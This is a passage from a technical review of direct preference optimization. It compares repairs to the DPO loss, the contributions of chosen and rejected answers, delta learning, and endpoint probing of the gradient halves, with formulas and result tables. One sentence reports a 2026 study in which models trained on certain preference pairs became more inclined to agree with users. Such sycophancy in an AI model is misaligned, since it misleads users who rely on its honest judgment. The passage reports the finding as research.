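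Some of the 16 DPO-Shift settings tested beat DPO on MT-Bench, by up to 0.23 points for Llama and 0.17 for Qwen. However, MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and the best of 16 settings will often look better by chance. DPO-Shift also won direct comparisons with DPO when f was close to 1. The judge in these comparisons was told to consider how close each model's answer was to a reference answer from the dataset, which favours a method that stays close to the chosen answers.

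### Where the repairs seem to help

The repairs look more useful in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* reviews earlier studies that found DPO tends to harm mathematical and other reasoning. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *As Simple as Fine-Tuning*, point out that two solutions to a mathematics problem may differ in a single token. Suppose the reference model finds the right and wrong tokens equally likely, and training brings them to 0.80 and 0.05. The model now prefers the right token 16 to 1, but the margin is only 2.8. With β at 0.1, the pair's weight falls only from 0.50 to 0.43, so DPO keeps pushing the two solutions apart nearly as hard as before, even though they share almost all of their text.

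Sun and colleagues tested BPO on problems of this kind. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and they paired a correct one with an incorrect one for training. With BPO, the probability of the chosen answers rose above its level under the reference model and kept rising, while with DPO it fell. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 35.0% before training, 41.0% after DPO and 46.7% after BPO. This version of BPO also replaces DPO's logistic loss with a hinge loss. With the logistic loss, BPO reached 44.5%, so the new margin alone accounts for 3.5 points of the gain over DPO.

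Here the probability and the behaviour improved together, but most of the gain in the average score comes from AIME 2024, a test of only 30 problems. DPO solved two of them and BPO with the hinge loss solved nine. Because the average counts every benchmark equally, those seven extra problems account for 4.7 of the 5.7 points by which BPO's average exceeds DPO's. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, DPO scored 71.2% and BPO scored 75.8%. An SFT model that Sun and colleagues include for comparison averaged 44.4%, about the same as BPO with the logistic loss.

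BPO worked best with k set to 0.5 for the logistic loss and 0.3 for the hinge loss. Since each step updates whichever side is behind, training tends to keep r⁺ and −k · r⁻ about equal. A k of 0.3 therefore lets the rejected answer fall about three times as far as the chosen one rises. BPO is designed to ensure that the chosen answer gains, but it still worked best when the rejected answer moved further than the chosen one.

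*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) fixes the loss by accounting for the answers outside the pair. It treats these as one combined answer and adds comparisons in which the combined answer ties with the chosen answer and with the rejected one. At least when individual answers are long, the combined answer has nearly all the probability before and after training, so the ties simply pull the chosen and rejected answers back towards their original probabilities.

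Under this loss, called PRO, the chosen answers became more likely. Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and report each method's best result over several values of β. The IFEval score rose from 19.2 with DPO to 29.0 with PRO, and the MT-Bench score from 5.52 to 6.06. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, another test of chat answers, hardly changed (19.8% with DPO and 19.6% with PRO), and neither did the score on ARC, a science quiz. In a separate run with Pythia-6.9B, DPO's answers grew much longer and worse during training, while PRO's did not. PRO may therefore help mainly by preventing this degeneration, and the higher probability of the chosen answers may be a side effect.

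Mao and colleagues also limit the damage done by training against rejected answers. In their loss, the push on a rejected token's logit shrinks in proportion to the token's probability, whereas in DPO the push includes a factor of 1 − p, which grows slightly as the token becomes less likely. Their method matched the best existing ones on two chat benchmarks, and their models lost less ability on four reasoning benchmarks. They also note that earlier methods with added SFT terms kept models from collapsing on mathematical data but performed poorly on several chat benchmarks.

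A reward model's scores can be used to decide which rejected answers to push down less. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, describes MaPPO, which pushes less on the rejected answer when the two answers have similar scores, such as two correct solutions scored 0.95 and 0.91. In one comparison, the chosen answer's log-probability fell from −14.3 to −121.5 with DPO but rose to −10.4 with MaPPO. The gap between the answers was almost as wide with MaPPO (311) as with DPO (322), so the large fall was not necessary to separate them. Lan reports better chat scores with MaPPO than with DPO, but MaPPO also learns from the reward scores, which plain DPO does not use.

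A decline in the chosen answers' probability does not always need fixing. In *ACPO* (2026), which proposes a similar method for models that handle images and text, the chosen answers' implicit reward, β · log(π/π_ref), drops under DPO from an early peak to about +2. A positive value means the chosen answers are still more likely than they were at the start of training. Keeping their probability up also does not prevent other harm. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) examines a version of DPO with an SFT term that largely stops the decline, and finds that training still makes the model worse at some tasks. It also cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed the original after a statistical correction for the number of tests.

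### Likelihood as a measure of quality

Shi and colleagues examined more directly how the chosen answer's likelihood relates to quality. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and a second preference dataset, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss with six settings each. Throughout training, they recorded the average log-probability of held-out chosen answers. They used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other chat models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo.

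Models that gave chosen answers a higher probability did not reliably perform better. A curve fitted the relationship between likelihood and win probability with about a quarter less error than a straight line. The best models did not always give chosen answers the highest probability and rejected answers the lowest. With DPO and IPO, very wide gaps between the two after the first 1,000 steps were associated with worse answers. Models with higher likelihoods recalled facts better, while those with slightly lower likelihoods gave more varied answers and did better on the open-ended prompts.

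These are correlations across checkpoints and settings. A model early in training may assign high probability to the chosen answers and still do badly because it has learned very little. The results show that likelihood is a poor measure of quality, but not that raising it is useless. The DPO-Shift experiment is a stronger test of whether raising it helps, because it compares models with the same amount of training.

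Shi and colleagues also found two signs that the chosen answer's falling likelihood has begun to do harm. The first is a fall in the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, after an initial rise. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over these tokens. It rises at first because the chosen answer's tokens are still ahead of the alternatives, but by less. If it then starts to fall, other tokens have become more likely than the chosen ones. The second sign is a drop in the total probability of the top ten tokens, which makes random or confused output more likely. Both signs depend on what replaces the chosen answer, so the same fall in its probability can harm one model but not another.

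### Removing pairs that are too similar

The remaining kind of repair removes the pairs that cause the most displacement and leaves the loss unchanged. Razin and colleagues compared it with adding an SFT term in their refusal experiment, where DPO had made two chat models refuse fewer harmful requests. Training on all of the roughly 370 pairs with the SFT term prevented the drop, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, about 18 pairs, raised refusal rates more.

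The filter also changes what the model learns from the data. Pairs of two refusals or two harmful answers tend to have high scores and be removed, so the remaining pairs mostly contain one refusal and one harmful answer, which is the contrast the model needs to learn. An SFT term cannot add that contrast to a pair of refusals, and when both answers are harmful, it trains the model to imitate one of them.

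This result is evidence that weak positive updates were not the main fault in this case, because the SFT term strengthened those updates on every pair and a clearer contrast between the two answers still achieved more. It does not mean that positive updates are unimportant, since training on low-scoring pairs also tends to make the chosen answers more probable, as the UltraFeedback experiment showed.

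## What chosen and rejected answers each contribute as data

Another way to test the claim is to keep the loss fixed and change the answers. If preference training teaches mainly what to avoid, changing the rejected answers should affect the trained model more than changing the chosen ones. Pan and colleagues ran the most direct test of this and found that the chosen answers had the larger effect. But other experiments, one of them with the same starting model, show that rejected answers can matter a lot and that chosen answers need not be good.

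### Varying one side of the pair

Pan and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had been through SFT but not preference training. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a public collection of conversations, and gathered five answers to each. They used a reward model's scores to sort the answers into best, high, medium, low and worst tiers. In one series of DPO runs, the chosen answer was always the best one, and the rejected answer's tier varied from run to run. In the other series, the rejected answer was always the worst one, and the chosen answer's tier varied.

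These are the results on UltraFeedback, averaged over three runs. The AlpacaEval 2 scores include a correction for answer length, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions:

| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | | 12.7 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
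| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

Improving the chosen answers from low to best quality raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points, while changing the quality of the rejected answers shifted it by at most 2.9. The Open Assistant runs showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. But even low-quality chosen answers doubled the model's score, so more than half of the largest gain did not require good chosen answers. On GSM8K, the quality of the chosen and rejected answers made little difference.

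Improving the chosen answer also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected one. To separate the two effects, Pan and colleagues built datasets with identical chosen answers and different rejected ones. When the average gap shrank from 3.54 to 1.92 points on the reward model's scale, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 1.4 points, from 33.0 to 31.6. In another set of pairs, the gap grew from 1.34 to 4.51, and the score rose by 0.8 points, from 28.4 to 29.2. When the chosen answers improved and the gap stayed roughly the same, the score rose by 7 to 9 points.

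The comparison with SFT fits the claim about avoidance even less well. SFT on the best answers, with no rejected answers, scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2. A form of online DPO that used the same chosen answers and had the model write rejected answers during training scored 37.6. Imitating the best answers could therefore produce 93% of online DPO's gain.

One of their results is an exception, however. When rejected answers written by the model itself made up 10% of the data, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, although the average quality of the chosen answers stayed the same. That gain is larger than the effect of any change in the rejected tier. Other properties of rejected answers evidently matter, even if the reward model's score for them may matter little.

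### The ratio behind the best policy

Pan and colleagues also derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss for a given dataset. For one prompt, let p⁺(y) be the share of chosen answers that are y, and p⁻(y) its share of the rejected answers. If chosen and rejected answers are independent draws, the best policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · ( p⁺(y) / p⁻(y) )^(1/β).

For any two answers a and b, the data contain pairs with a chosen over b in proportion to p⁺(a) · p⁻(b), and pairs with b chosen over a in proportion to p⁺(b) · p⁻(a). The loss is lowest when the policy's implied preference probabilities match these proportions. They match for every pair of answers if β · log(π/π_ref) equals log(p⁺/p⁻) plus a constant, and solving for π gives the formula. The derivation does not assume that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

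In the formula, doubling how often an answer is chosen has the same effect as halving how often it is rejected. Pan and colleagues argue that rejected answers can still matter less because of where the distributions of chosen and rejected answers overlap. Suppose an answer makes up 1% of the chosen answers and 30% of the rejected ones. The ratio of chosen to rejected share is 0.033, and it drops to 0.017 if the rejected share doubles. The trained model will hardly ever write the answer in either case. Making rejected answers worse therefore has little effect once they no longer resemble the chosen ones.

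They also infer that the chosen answers limit what DPO can achieve, and consider it unreasonable to expect a model to write much better answers than those. This is true in one special case: if β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the formula reduces to p⁺, and the best policy just reproduces the chosen answers. In other cases, the formula allows the model to surpass them. Here is an example with three kinds of answer:

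| Answer | Reference model | Chosen | Rejected | Ratio | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.0 | 30% | 95% |
| Decent | 60% | 60% | 45% | 1.33 | 61% | 5% |
| Bad | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.6 | 9% | 0% |

The chosen answers are worse on average than what the model already writes, so imitating them perfectly would halve its share of excellent answers. But excellent answers are twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, and DPO with β at 0.1 raises that ratio to the tenth power. This calculation assumes a dataset that compares all three kinds of answer many times. With one pair per prompt, a network can only approach the calculated policy by generalising across prompts.

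The formula assumes a fixed dataset. For online DPO, in which the policy writes the rejected answers during training, Pan and colleagues have a separate theorem to explain why the result was so close to SFT. Early in training, the weight σ(−βm) is close to one half for every pair. The rejected answers are fresh, unfiltered samples from the policy, so the negative updates cancel on average, as they did in the earlier discussion of on-policy sampling, and the SFT gradient on the chosen answers remains. Including the next term in the expansion of the weight gives

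∇L ≈ (β/2) · ∇( SFT loss + (β/2) · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ),

so this kind of online DPO is approximately SFT with a mild pull towards the reference model. The approximation needs βm to be small. If β is 0.1 and the margin reaches 20, the true weight is 0.12, while the linear expansion gives zero.

The cancellation also depends on the rejected answers being unfiltered. They are whatever the model happens to write, good or bad, so they contain no information about which of its answers are mistakes. If a test or a judge had selected them for being wrong, their gradients would not average to zero. The near-tie with SFT is therefore weak evidence about rejected answers that a grader has found to be bad.

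### Answers that never appear in the data

In another theorem, Pan and colleagues state that a DPO step does not change the probability of an answer that never occurs in the preference data. If this held for real models, DPO could not raise the probability of a good answer missing from the dataset, and the quality of the chosen answers would matter even more.

The proof assumes that training can separately adjust each answer's log-probability relative to the reference model. This can't be exactly right even in a model with a separate logit for every answer, because the probabilities have to sum to one. In the earlier example with four options, a DPO step on the second and fourth lowered the first option's probability from 0.60 to 0.40, even though that option wasn't in the pair. Only the ratio between the first and third options' probabilities stayed the same.

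Answers in a network also share parameters. The paper by Kim and colleagues, which has two authors in common with Pan's, contains the same theorem. Their single-pair experiment contradicts it, because an answer that was not in the pair but was similar in meaning to the chosen one became more likely. They acknowledge that their update rule does not predict this.

A much larger violation comes from Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on answers with a fixed number of bold section headings, and then counted the headings in its answers to new prompts:

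| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

When trained on pairs that preferred three headings to two, the model turned almost every word into a heading. No training answer had anywhere near the resulting 81 headings. The model had learned to use more headings, even though both answers in each pair had fewer than it would have written anyway, and nothing in the pairs indicated where to stop.

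### Weak answers, stronger model

Geng and colleagues hypothesized that the difference in quality between two answers (the delta) can improve a model even if both answers are worse than its own. They tested this on UltraFeedback after removing all answers by models about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. SFT on the remaining chosen answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same chosen answers, paired with worse ones, raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

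The gains were larger when Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model that Pan and colleagues used. They took every chosen answer from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and every rejected one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, without using a judge to compare them. Training on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, for which GPT-4o had picked the best answers from much larger models, gave 63.0. When the chosen answers came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which itself averages only 45.8, and the rejected ones from a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the average still rose to 59.3.

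To explain how this can work, they analyse a much simpler learner, a logistic regression that assigns label 0 or 1 to a random vector x. The student and its two teachers are each represented by a vector θ, and a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its θ and the true vector. Both teachers label the data, and the student is trained to prefer the better teacher's label y⁺ to the worse teacher's label y⁻. The gradient of the log-probability of a label y is (y − p) · x, where p is the student's probability for label 1. Subtracting the rejected label's gradient from the chosen label's gradient cancels p and leaves (y⁺ − y⁻) · x. Averaged over random inputs, this difference points in the direction of the better teacher's vector minus the worse teacher's, with both scaled to length one.

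The component of that difference along the true vector is the better teacher's cosine with the truth minus the worse teacher's. If the cosines are 0.3 and 0.1, the teachers are right about 60% and 53% of the time. A student with a cosine of 0.8 is right about 80% of the time. Imitating the better teacher would make this student less accurate, but the difference between the teachers still points towards the truth. The rest of the difference is noise from the teachers' mistakes. In high dimensions this noise rarely lines up with the student's mistakes, so the student probably improves as long as training stops in time. With only two labels, though, lowering one is the same as raising the other, so in this model learning what to avoid cannot be separated from learning what to do.

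Geng and colleagues also trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models, so their findings can be compared with those of Pan and colleagues. Results improved as the quality gap grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers helped until they were about as good as the trained model's own, but added little beyond that. SFT helped only when the answers came from a stronger model.

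In Pan and colleagues' experiment, SFT on the best answers nearly tripled the AlpacaEval 2 score, so by that measure the model had a lot to gain from imitating them. In the weak-data experiments, the model had little or nothing to gain from imitation. This difference explains much of the disagreement but not all of it. On AlpacaEval 2, the Tülu model trained on the 3-billion-parameter model's answers scored 36.1, about the same as Pan and colleagues' best fixed-tier run, although the model that wrote the chosen answers scores only 17.8. The two teams used different prompts and amounts of data, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a model can outscore the one that wrote its chosen answers.

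Preference training can make a model worse if the rejected answers are too good. Geng and colleagues trained the Tülu model with chosen answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter models. The Tülu model got worse, and it became less likely to produce either kind of answer. The researchers suspect that training was suppressing behaviour that was better than the model's own.

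*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, describes the same contrast between SFT and DPO in a full training pipeline. Further SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B lowered scores on every task, probably because the model had already seen better data. DPO with those answers as chosen and answers from Qwen3-0.6B as rejected brought strong gains in mathematics and code.

### What the difference consists of

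A gap in average quality between chosen and rejected answers is not always enough for preference training to help. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, took the prompts from an existing preference dataset and replaced the answers with ones from a single pair of models, always marking the larger model's answer as preferred. The original dataset, which has answers from many models ranked by a judge, raised the average score of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by 4.8 points. The single-pair data changed it by −0.1 points. Six other models also gained much less from single-pair data, and three of them got worse.

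Their explanation is that two fixed models differ in style as well as quality. If a fraction p⁺ of the larger model's answers has some feature, such as bullet points, and a fraction p⁻ of the smaller model's does, then someone who looks only at that feature can identify the chosen answer with accuracy

1/2 + |p⁺ − p⁻|/2.

If one model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the other in 30%, someone could tell which model wrote which answer 80% of the time by looking only for bullet points and guessing when both or neither answer has them. Collecting more pairs doesn't reduce that accuracy. DPO can then widen the margin between chosen and rejected answers by learning the style, as Llama did with headings. Drawing answers from more models, even without a judge, partly fixed the problem for most of the trained models. Differences that nobody intended to teach can also affect behaviour.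 In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), models trained on pairs like these became more inclined to agree with the user.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested whether the useful difference in mathematics is that one solution is correct and the other is not. They trained Nemotron-8B on solutions by a smaller Nemotron model in all four combinations:

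| Chosen solution | Rejected solution | Average on science and theorem questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | 57.26 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 57.09 |
| Correct | Correct | 56.72 |
| Incorrect | Correct | 56.63 |

On mathematics itself, all four combinations beat the starting model's 71.1%, with scores between 71.9% and 73.0%. Lee and colleagues take the advantage of incorrect rejected solutions in the table as a hint that learning to avoid flawed reasoning transfers better than imitating correct solutions, but the advantage is only about half a point. Oddly, even training the model to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones improved it. When Geng and colleagues reversed their pairs, the model got worse, as one would expect if models learn from the difference between the answers. Some of the gain in Lee and colleagues' experiment therefore probably came from something other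 than that difference.

### What makes a rejected answer useful

A wrong solution usually contains many correct steps, and a negative update on the whole text makes those less likely too. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) showed early on how much this can matter in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on more of this data improved the models slowly. By the paper's fitted curves, doubling the number of solutions lowered the error rate by about 10% on GSM8K and 3% on the harder MATH benchmark. When the model had written the correct solutions itself, about half as many gave the same improvement. But a solution can reach the right answer despite an irrelevant or mistaken step, and SFT teaches that step too.

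Standard DPO, with incorrect solutions as the rejected answers, largely stopped improving as the number of problems grew. A per-step version did much better. It looks for the first step after which the model's own continuations can no longer be expected to reach the right answer, and rejects the solution only up to that step. This worked as well as having eight times as many correct solutions to imitate. The incorrect solutions were valuable because the training could locate the mistakes in them.

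More recent evidence comes from Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, who varied only the source of the rejected answers. They first trained Qwen2.5 models on about 76,000 programming solutions by GPT-4o. They then ran DPO on about 24,000 other problems, with a correct GPT-4o solution as the chosen answer. Except for the gibberish, every rejected answer was a program that failed at least one test. The table gives the percentage of sampled programs that solved new problems:

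| Training | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on GPT-4o solutions | 55.6 | 60.2 | 62.9 | 65.2 |
| + more SFT on the chosen answers | 56.3 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| + DPO against gibberish | 57.4 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.2 |
| + DPO against the model's own wrong answers | 52.7 | 58.2 | 63.1 | 65.1 |
| + DPO against a smaller model's wrong answers to other problems | 58.6 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 66.4 |
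| + DPO against a smaller model's wrong answers to the same problems | 58.5 | 62.6 | 65.5 | 67.5 |

DPO with gibberish as the rejected answers gave almost the same results as more SFT, except in the smallest model. Using real wrong answers from a smaller model instead gave results 1 to 2.5 points better than SFT. Most of this benefit remained when the rejected programs were written for different problems, so much of it cannot come from correcting problem-specific mistakes. Using programs with shuffled tokens as the rejected answers also worked slightly better than using gibberish.

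The table also helps explain why Pan and colleagues found that rejected answers contributed so little. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 50.4% before any training, so imitating GPT-4o gave it almost 10 points. Training on more GPT-4o solutions added only 0.7 points, and DPO against a smaller model's mistakes added 1.7 points more than that. Pan and colleagues' model had not yet learned from its chosen answers when DPO began, so it could still gain most of the benefit of imitation. In both cases the chosen answers had the larger effect overall, and the rejected ones became relatively more important once further imitation added little.

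The poor results with the model's own mistakes are harder to explain. Cai and colleagues link them to probability, because the trained model did worse the more likely the rejected answers were under the reference model. To check this, they sampled eight wrong programs per problem from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and rejected either a likely or an unlikely one, matching the two for test results and length. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 63.1% when trained to reject the unlikely programs and 61.9% when trained to reject the likely ones.

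This appears to contradict the idea that negative updates are safer on likely answers, because updates on unlikely ones squeeze probability towards the model's most likely answer. But squeezing helps when that answer is usually right, as it may be after SFT on 76,000 correct programs. The scores from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely token, support this interpretation. With greedy decoding, the 72-billion-parameter model scored 65.1% after SFT, 68.0% after DPO against its own mistakes, and 68.3% after DPO against the 7-billion-parameter model's mistakes. The 0.3-point gap between the two DPO scores is much smaller than the 2.4-point gap in the table. Training against its own mistakes therefore improved the model's greedy answers almost as much as training against the smaller model's did, but it did not make the random samples more reliable.

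None of these experiments can show how much of a gain comes from the negative updates. Changing the rejected answers also changes the positive half of DPO, because the two halves share a weight that shrinks as the margin grows. In Cai and colleagues' runs, the models suppressed gibberish more strongly than they suppressed any real program, which would also have weakened the push towards the chosen answers. Finding out how much each half contributes requires measuring their effects separately during training.

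## The two halves of the update measured separately

Wang and colleagues (see the section on the loss) examine the gradients of the positive and negative halves of the update separately during training, without changing the training run itself. Their method, *endpoint probing*, measures how far a step on each half would move the model towards the answers it gives after training.

### Endpoint probing

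When a training run has finished, Wang and colleagues have the final model answer a set of prompts, always picking its most likely token. These answers are the endpoints. They then return to checkpoints saved during the run and treat the endpoints as if they were targets for SFT. The endpoint loss at a checkpoint is the average of −log π(y′|x′), where x′ is a prompt and y′ is the final model's answer to it. Write e for the gradient of this loss and ∇L for the gradient of the training loss. For a training step of size η,

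fall in endpoint loss ≈ η · ⟨e, ∇L⟩.

If the inner product is positive, the step makes the final answers more likely. The DPO gradient is a sum of two terms, ∇L⁺ for raising the chosen answers and ∇L⁻ for lowering the rejected ones, and the inner product splits in the same way:

⟨e, ∇L⟩ = ⟨e, ∇L⁺⟩ + ⟨e, ∇L⁻⟩.

Suppose the inner product is 5 for the positive half and −3 for the negative half, and the step size is 0.01. The endpoint loss then falls by about 0.02, because the positive half lowers it by 0.05 and the negative half raises it by 0.03.

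The likelihoods recorded during training show only the combined effect of the two halves of the update, because each step applies both together. Training a second model with one half removed would not recover the separate effects, because after a few steps its parameters, and therefore its gradients, would differ from the original model's. Even within a single step, the separate effects add up exactly to the combined effect only in the first-order approximation.

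The approximation ignores curvature, but Wang and colleagues prove that its error is at most ½ · H · η² · ‖∇L‖², where H bounds how quickly e changes as the parameters move. Halving the step size halves the predicted change but quarters this bound, so the predicted sign is reliable when steps are small and the inner product is not close to zero. They also took real gradient steps from saved checkpoints, and the measured changes in the endpoint loss matched the predictions almost perfectly.

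That check concerns plain gradient steps. The training runs use AdamW, which averages over recent gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. Endpoint probing therefore describes the gradient passed to the optimizer, which can differ from the step the optimizer takes. Wang and colleagues also drop batches with extremely large gradients before computing the scores, and the DPO results look quite different if those batches stay in. Training only clips these gradients, which shortens them but keeps their direction, so the scores leave out gradients that contributed to the actual run.

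### DPO on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

The main DPO experiments use Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B. Both models were trained with SFT on UltraChat, a collection of conversations, and then with DPO on UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues took the prompts for the endpoints from UltraFeedback and from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH, which supplied out-of-distribution prompts.

On UltraFeedback prompts, the positive half of the update moved the model towards its final answers, and the two halves never switched roles. If preference training taught mainly what to avoid, we would expect the negative half to cause most of this movement, at least on prompts where the model had seen rejected answers.

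The out-of-distribution prompts gave a different picture. For Pythia-2.8B, the direction of each half changed roughly as follows:

| Training steps | Positive half | Negative half |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 3,500 | Towards the final answers | Away from them |
| About 3,500 to 5,500 | Towards | Towards |
| After about 5,500 | Away | Towards |

Qwen3-1.7B behaved similarly, and the roles also switched in an online DPO run. The gradients of the two halves stayed within the same order of magnitude, so the switch did not happen because one half outgrew the other.

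Wang and colleagues attribute the switch to overfitting. Early in training, raising the chosen answers teaches the model things that carry over to other prompts. Later, the same updates mostly fit details of those particular answers, which helps only on the training prompts. Lowering the rejected answers moves probability to other outputs that were already likely. The switch does not appear on the training prompts, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

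The negative half's lead late in training may reflect growing confidence rather than new learning about how to answer unfamiliar prompts. By then the model's answers are presumably close to the endpoints, so making the endpoints more likely mostly makes the model more confident in what it would write anyway. The squeezing effect does the same, because a negative update on an unlikely token raises the probability of the most likely one. However, squeezing alone does not explain why the two kinds of prompt differ, since it should occur on both.

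The endpoints record what the model ended up producing, whether or not it was good. If a model ended up repeating the same phrase, the repetitions would be its endpoints, and whichever half of the update had caused them would score well.

The first version of this work, *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?* (November 2025), drew its main results only from out-of-distribution prompts and described the influence of negative learning as "initially weak but gradually dominating". It included the comparison with training prompts as a check in an appendix. The version revised in October 2026 gives weight to both kinds of prompt and no longer describes DPO in general as dominated by the negative half.

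The result also depends on whether the model goes through SFT first. When Wang and colleagues ran DPO on Pythia-2.8B without SFT, the positive half dominated the movement towards the final answers and the negative half had little influence. They suspect that SFT lets the model fit the chosen answers quickly, after which the negative half dominates. This would partly explain why the rejected answers matter more late in training.

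Wang and colleagues tested whether a half that pushes away from the endpoints is useful by removing it. One run left out the negative half for the first 3,000 steps. Another continued from the checkpoint at step 6,000 without the positive half. Both changes lowered the *win rate*, the share of AlpacaEval prompts on which a judge model prefers the trained model's answer to the SFT model's. Wang and colleagues conclude that the opposing half acts as a regularizer. In their account, early negative updates keep the model from relying too heavily on the chosen answers, and late positive updates keep the negative updates from damaging the model. The result also means that endpoint scores don't measure how useful a half is, because removing a half changes where the model ends up.

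### Controlled DPO

If positive updates contribute more early and negative updates more late, a loss that follows this schedule might work better than DPO. Wang and colleagues tested one called *controlled DPO*:

L = −log σ( β · [ (1 − λ) · r⁺ − λ · r⁻ ] ),

where r⁺ and r⁻ are again the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities since the start. The number λ is 0 until step t₁, then rises evenly and reaches 1 at step t₂. At first the loss only raises the chosen answer. With λ at 0.25, the push on the chosen answer's log-probability is three times the push on the rejected one's. At 0.5 the two are equal, and the loss is the same as DPO's with β halved. Once λ reaches 1, training only lowers the rejected answer.

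In the illustrated schedules for Pythia-2.8B, training starts shifting from the positive half of the update to the negative half at step 2,500 or 3,000 and completes the shift between steps 5,500 and 8,000. Raising the chosen answers alone improved the win rate only a little. The win rate improved further as the negative half was phased in, then typically dropped when the negative half had nearly or completely replaced the positive half. The drop was large in two of the three illustrated runs.

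The gains at this intermediate stage are the best evidence in these experiments for the importance of rejected answers, because they came after the benefit of the chosen answers had largely run out. But the later drop shows that negative updates alone could not keep improving the model. The model had also been trained with positive updates twice, first in SFT and then in a separate phase, before the negative updates began. The opposite order might have made the negative half look weaker.

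The first version of the paper reports win rates averaged over five runs, using the best settings found for each method:

| Method | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.7% | 72.1% | 67.7% |
| Controlled DPO | 79.9% | 87.9% | 69.5% |

The differences are much larger than the variation between runs, which was at most 0.3 points. However, controlled DPO has two extra numbers to tune, t₁ and t₂, and trying more settings gives a method more chances to look good. It added almost 16 points on Qwen3-1.7B, but only about 2 or 3 on the other two models. DPO trained Qwen3-1.7B with a learning rate 100 times as high as Pythia's, although with batches 16 times as large, so the schedule may have helped there mainly by limiting damage from an aggressive run.

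### PPO and GRPO

PPO has no fixed set of chosen and rejected answers, so its positive half consists of the updates on tokens that did better than expected, and its negative half of the updates on tokens that did worse. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the score of the whole PPO update stayed near zero and was slightly negative, so a typical gradient step did little to move the model towards the final answers. The score was near zero because, throughout the runs, the positive half pushed towards the final answers while the negative half pushed away from them. The same opposition appeared in GRPO.

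Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative half sustains exploration by offsetting the positive half, so the model doesn't settle too soon on answers that happen to score well. They tested this by periodically weakening the negative half of the PPO update. Very small reductions raised the win rate, from 56.0% to 56.9% on Pythia-2.8B and from 57.1% to 61.2% on Qwen3-1.7B. Large or long reductions risked overfitting to early high-scoring answers. Ordinary PPO beat the SFT model only 56% to 57% of the time in these experiments, far less often than DPO did, so the results may not hold for runs in which PPO works well.

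GRPO gives each answer in a group a weight, called its *advantage*, and these weights help explain how negative updates could preserve alternatives. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) works out the weights for answers that are simply right or wrong. If a share p of the group is right, each right answer gets √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). With two right answers out of eight, the weights are 1.73 and −0.58. The total is 3.46 for the right answers and −3.46 for the wrong ones, so the two halves balance.

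*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) derives the effect of this balance on answers that the model did not sample. In a simple model with a separate logit for every answer, one step changes the logit of answer y by

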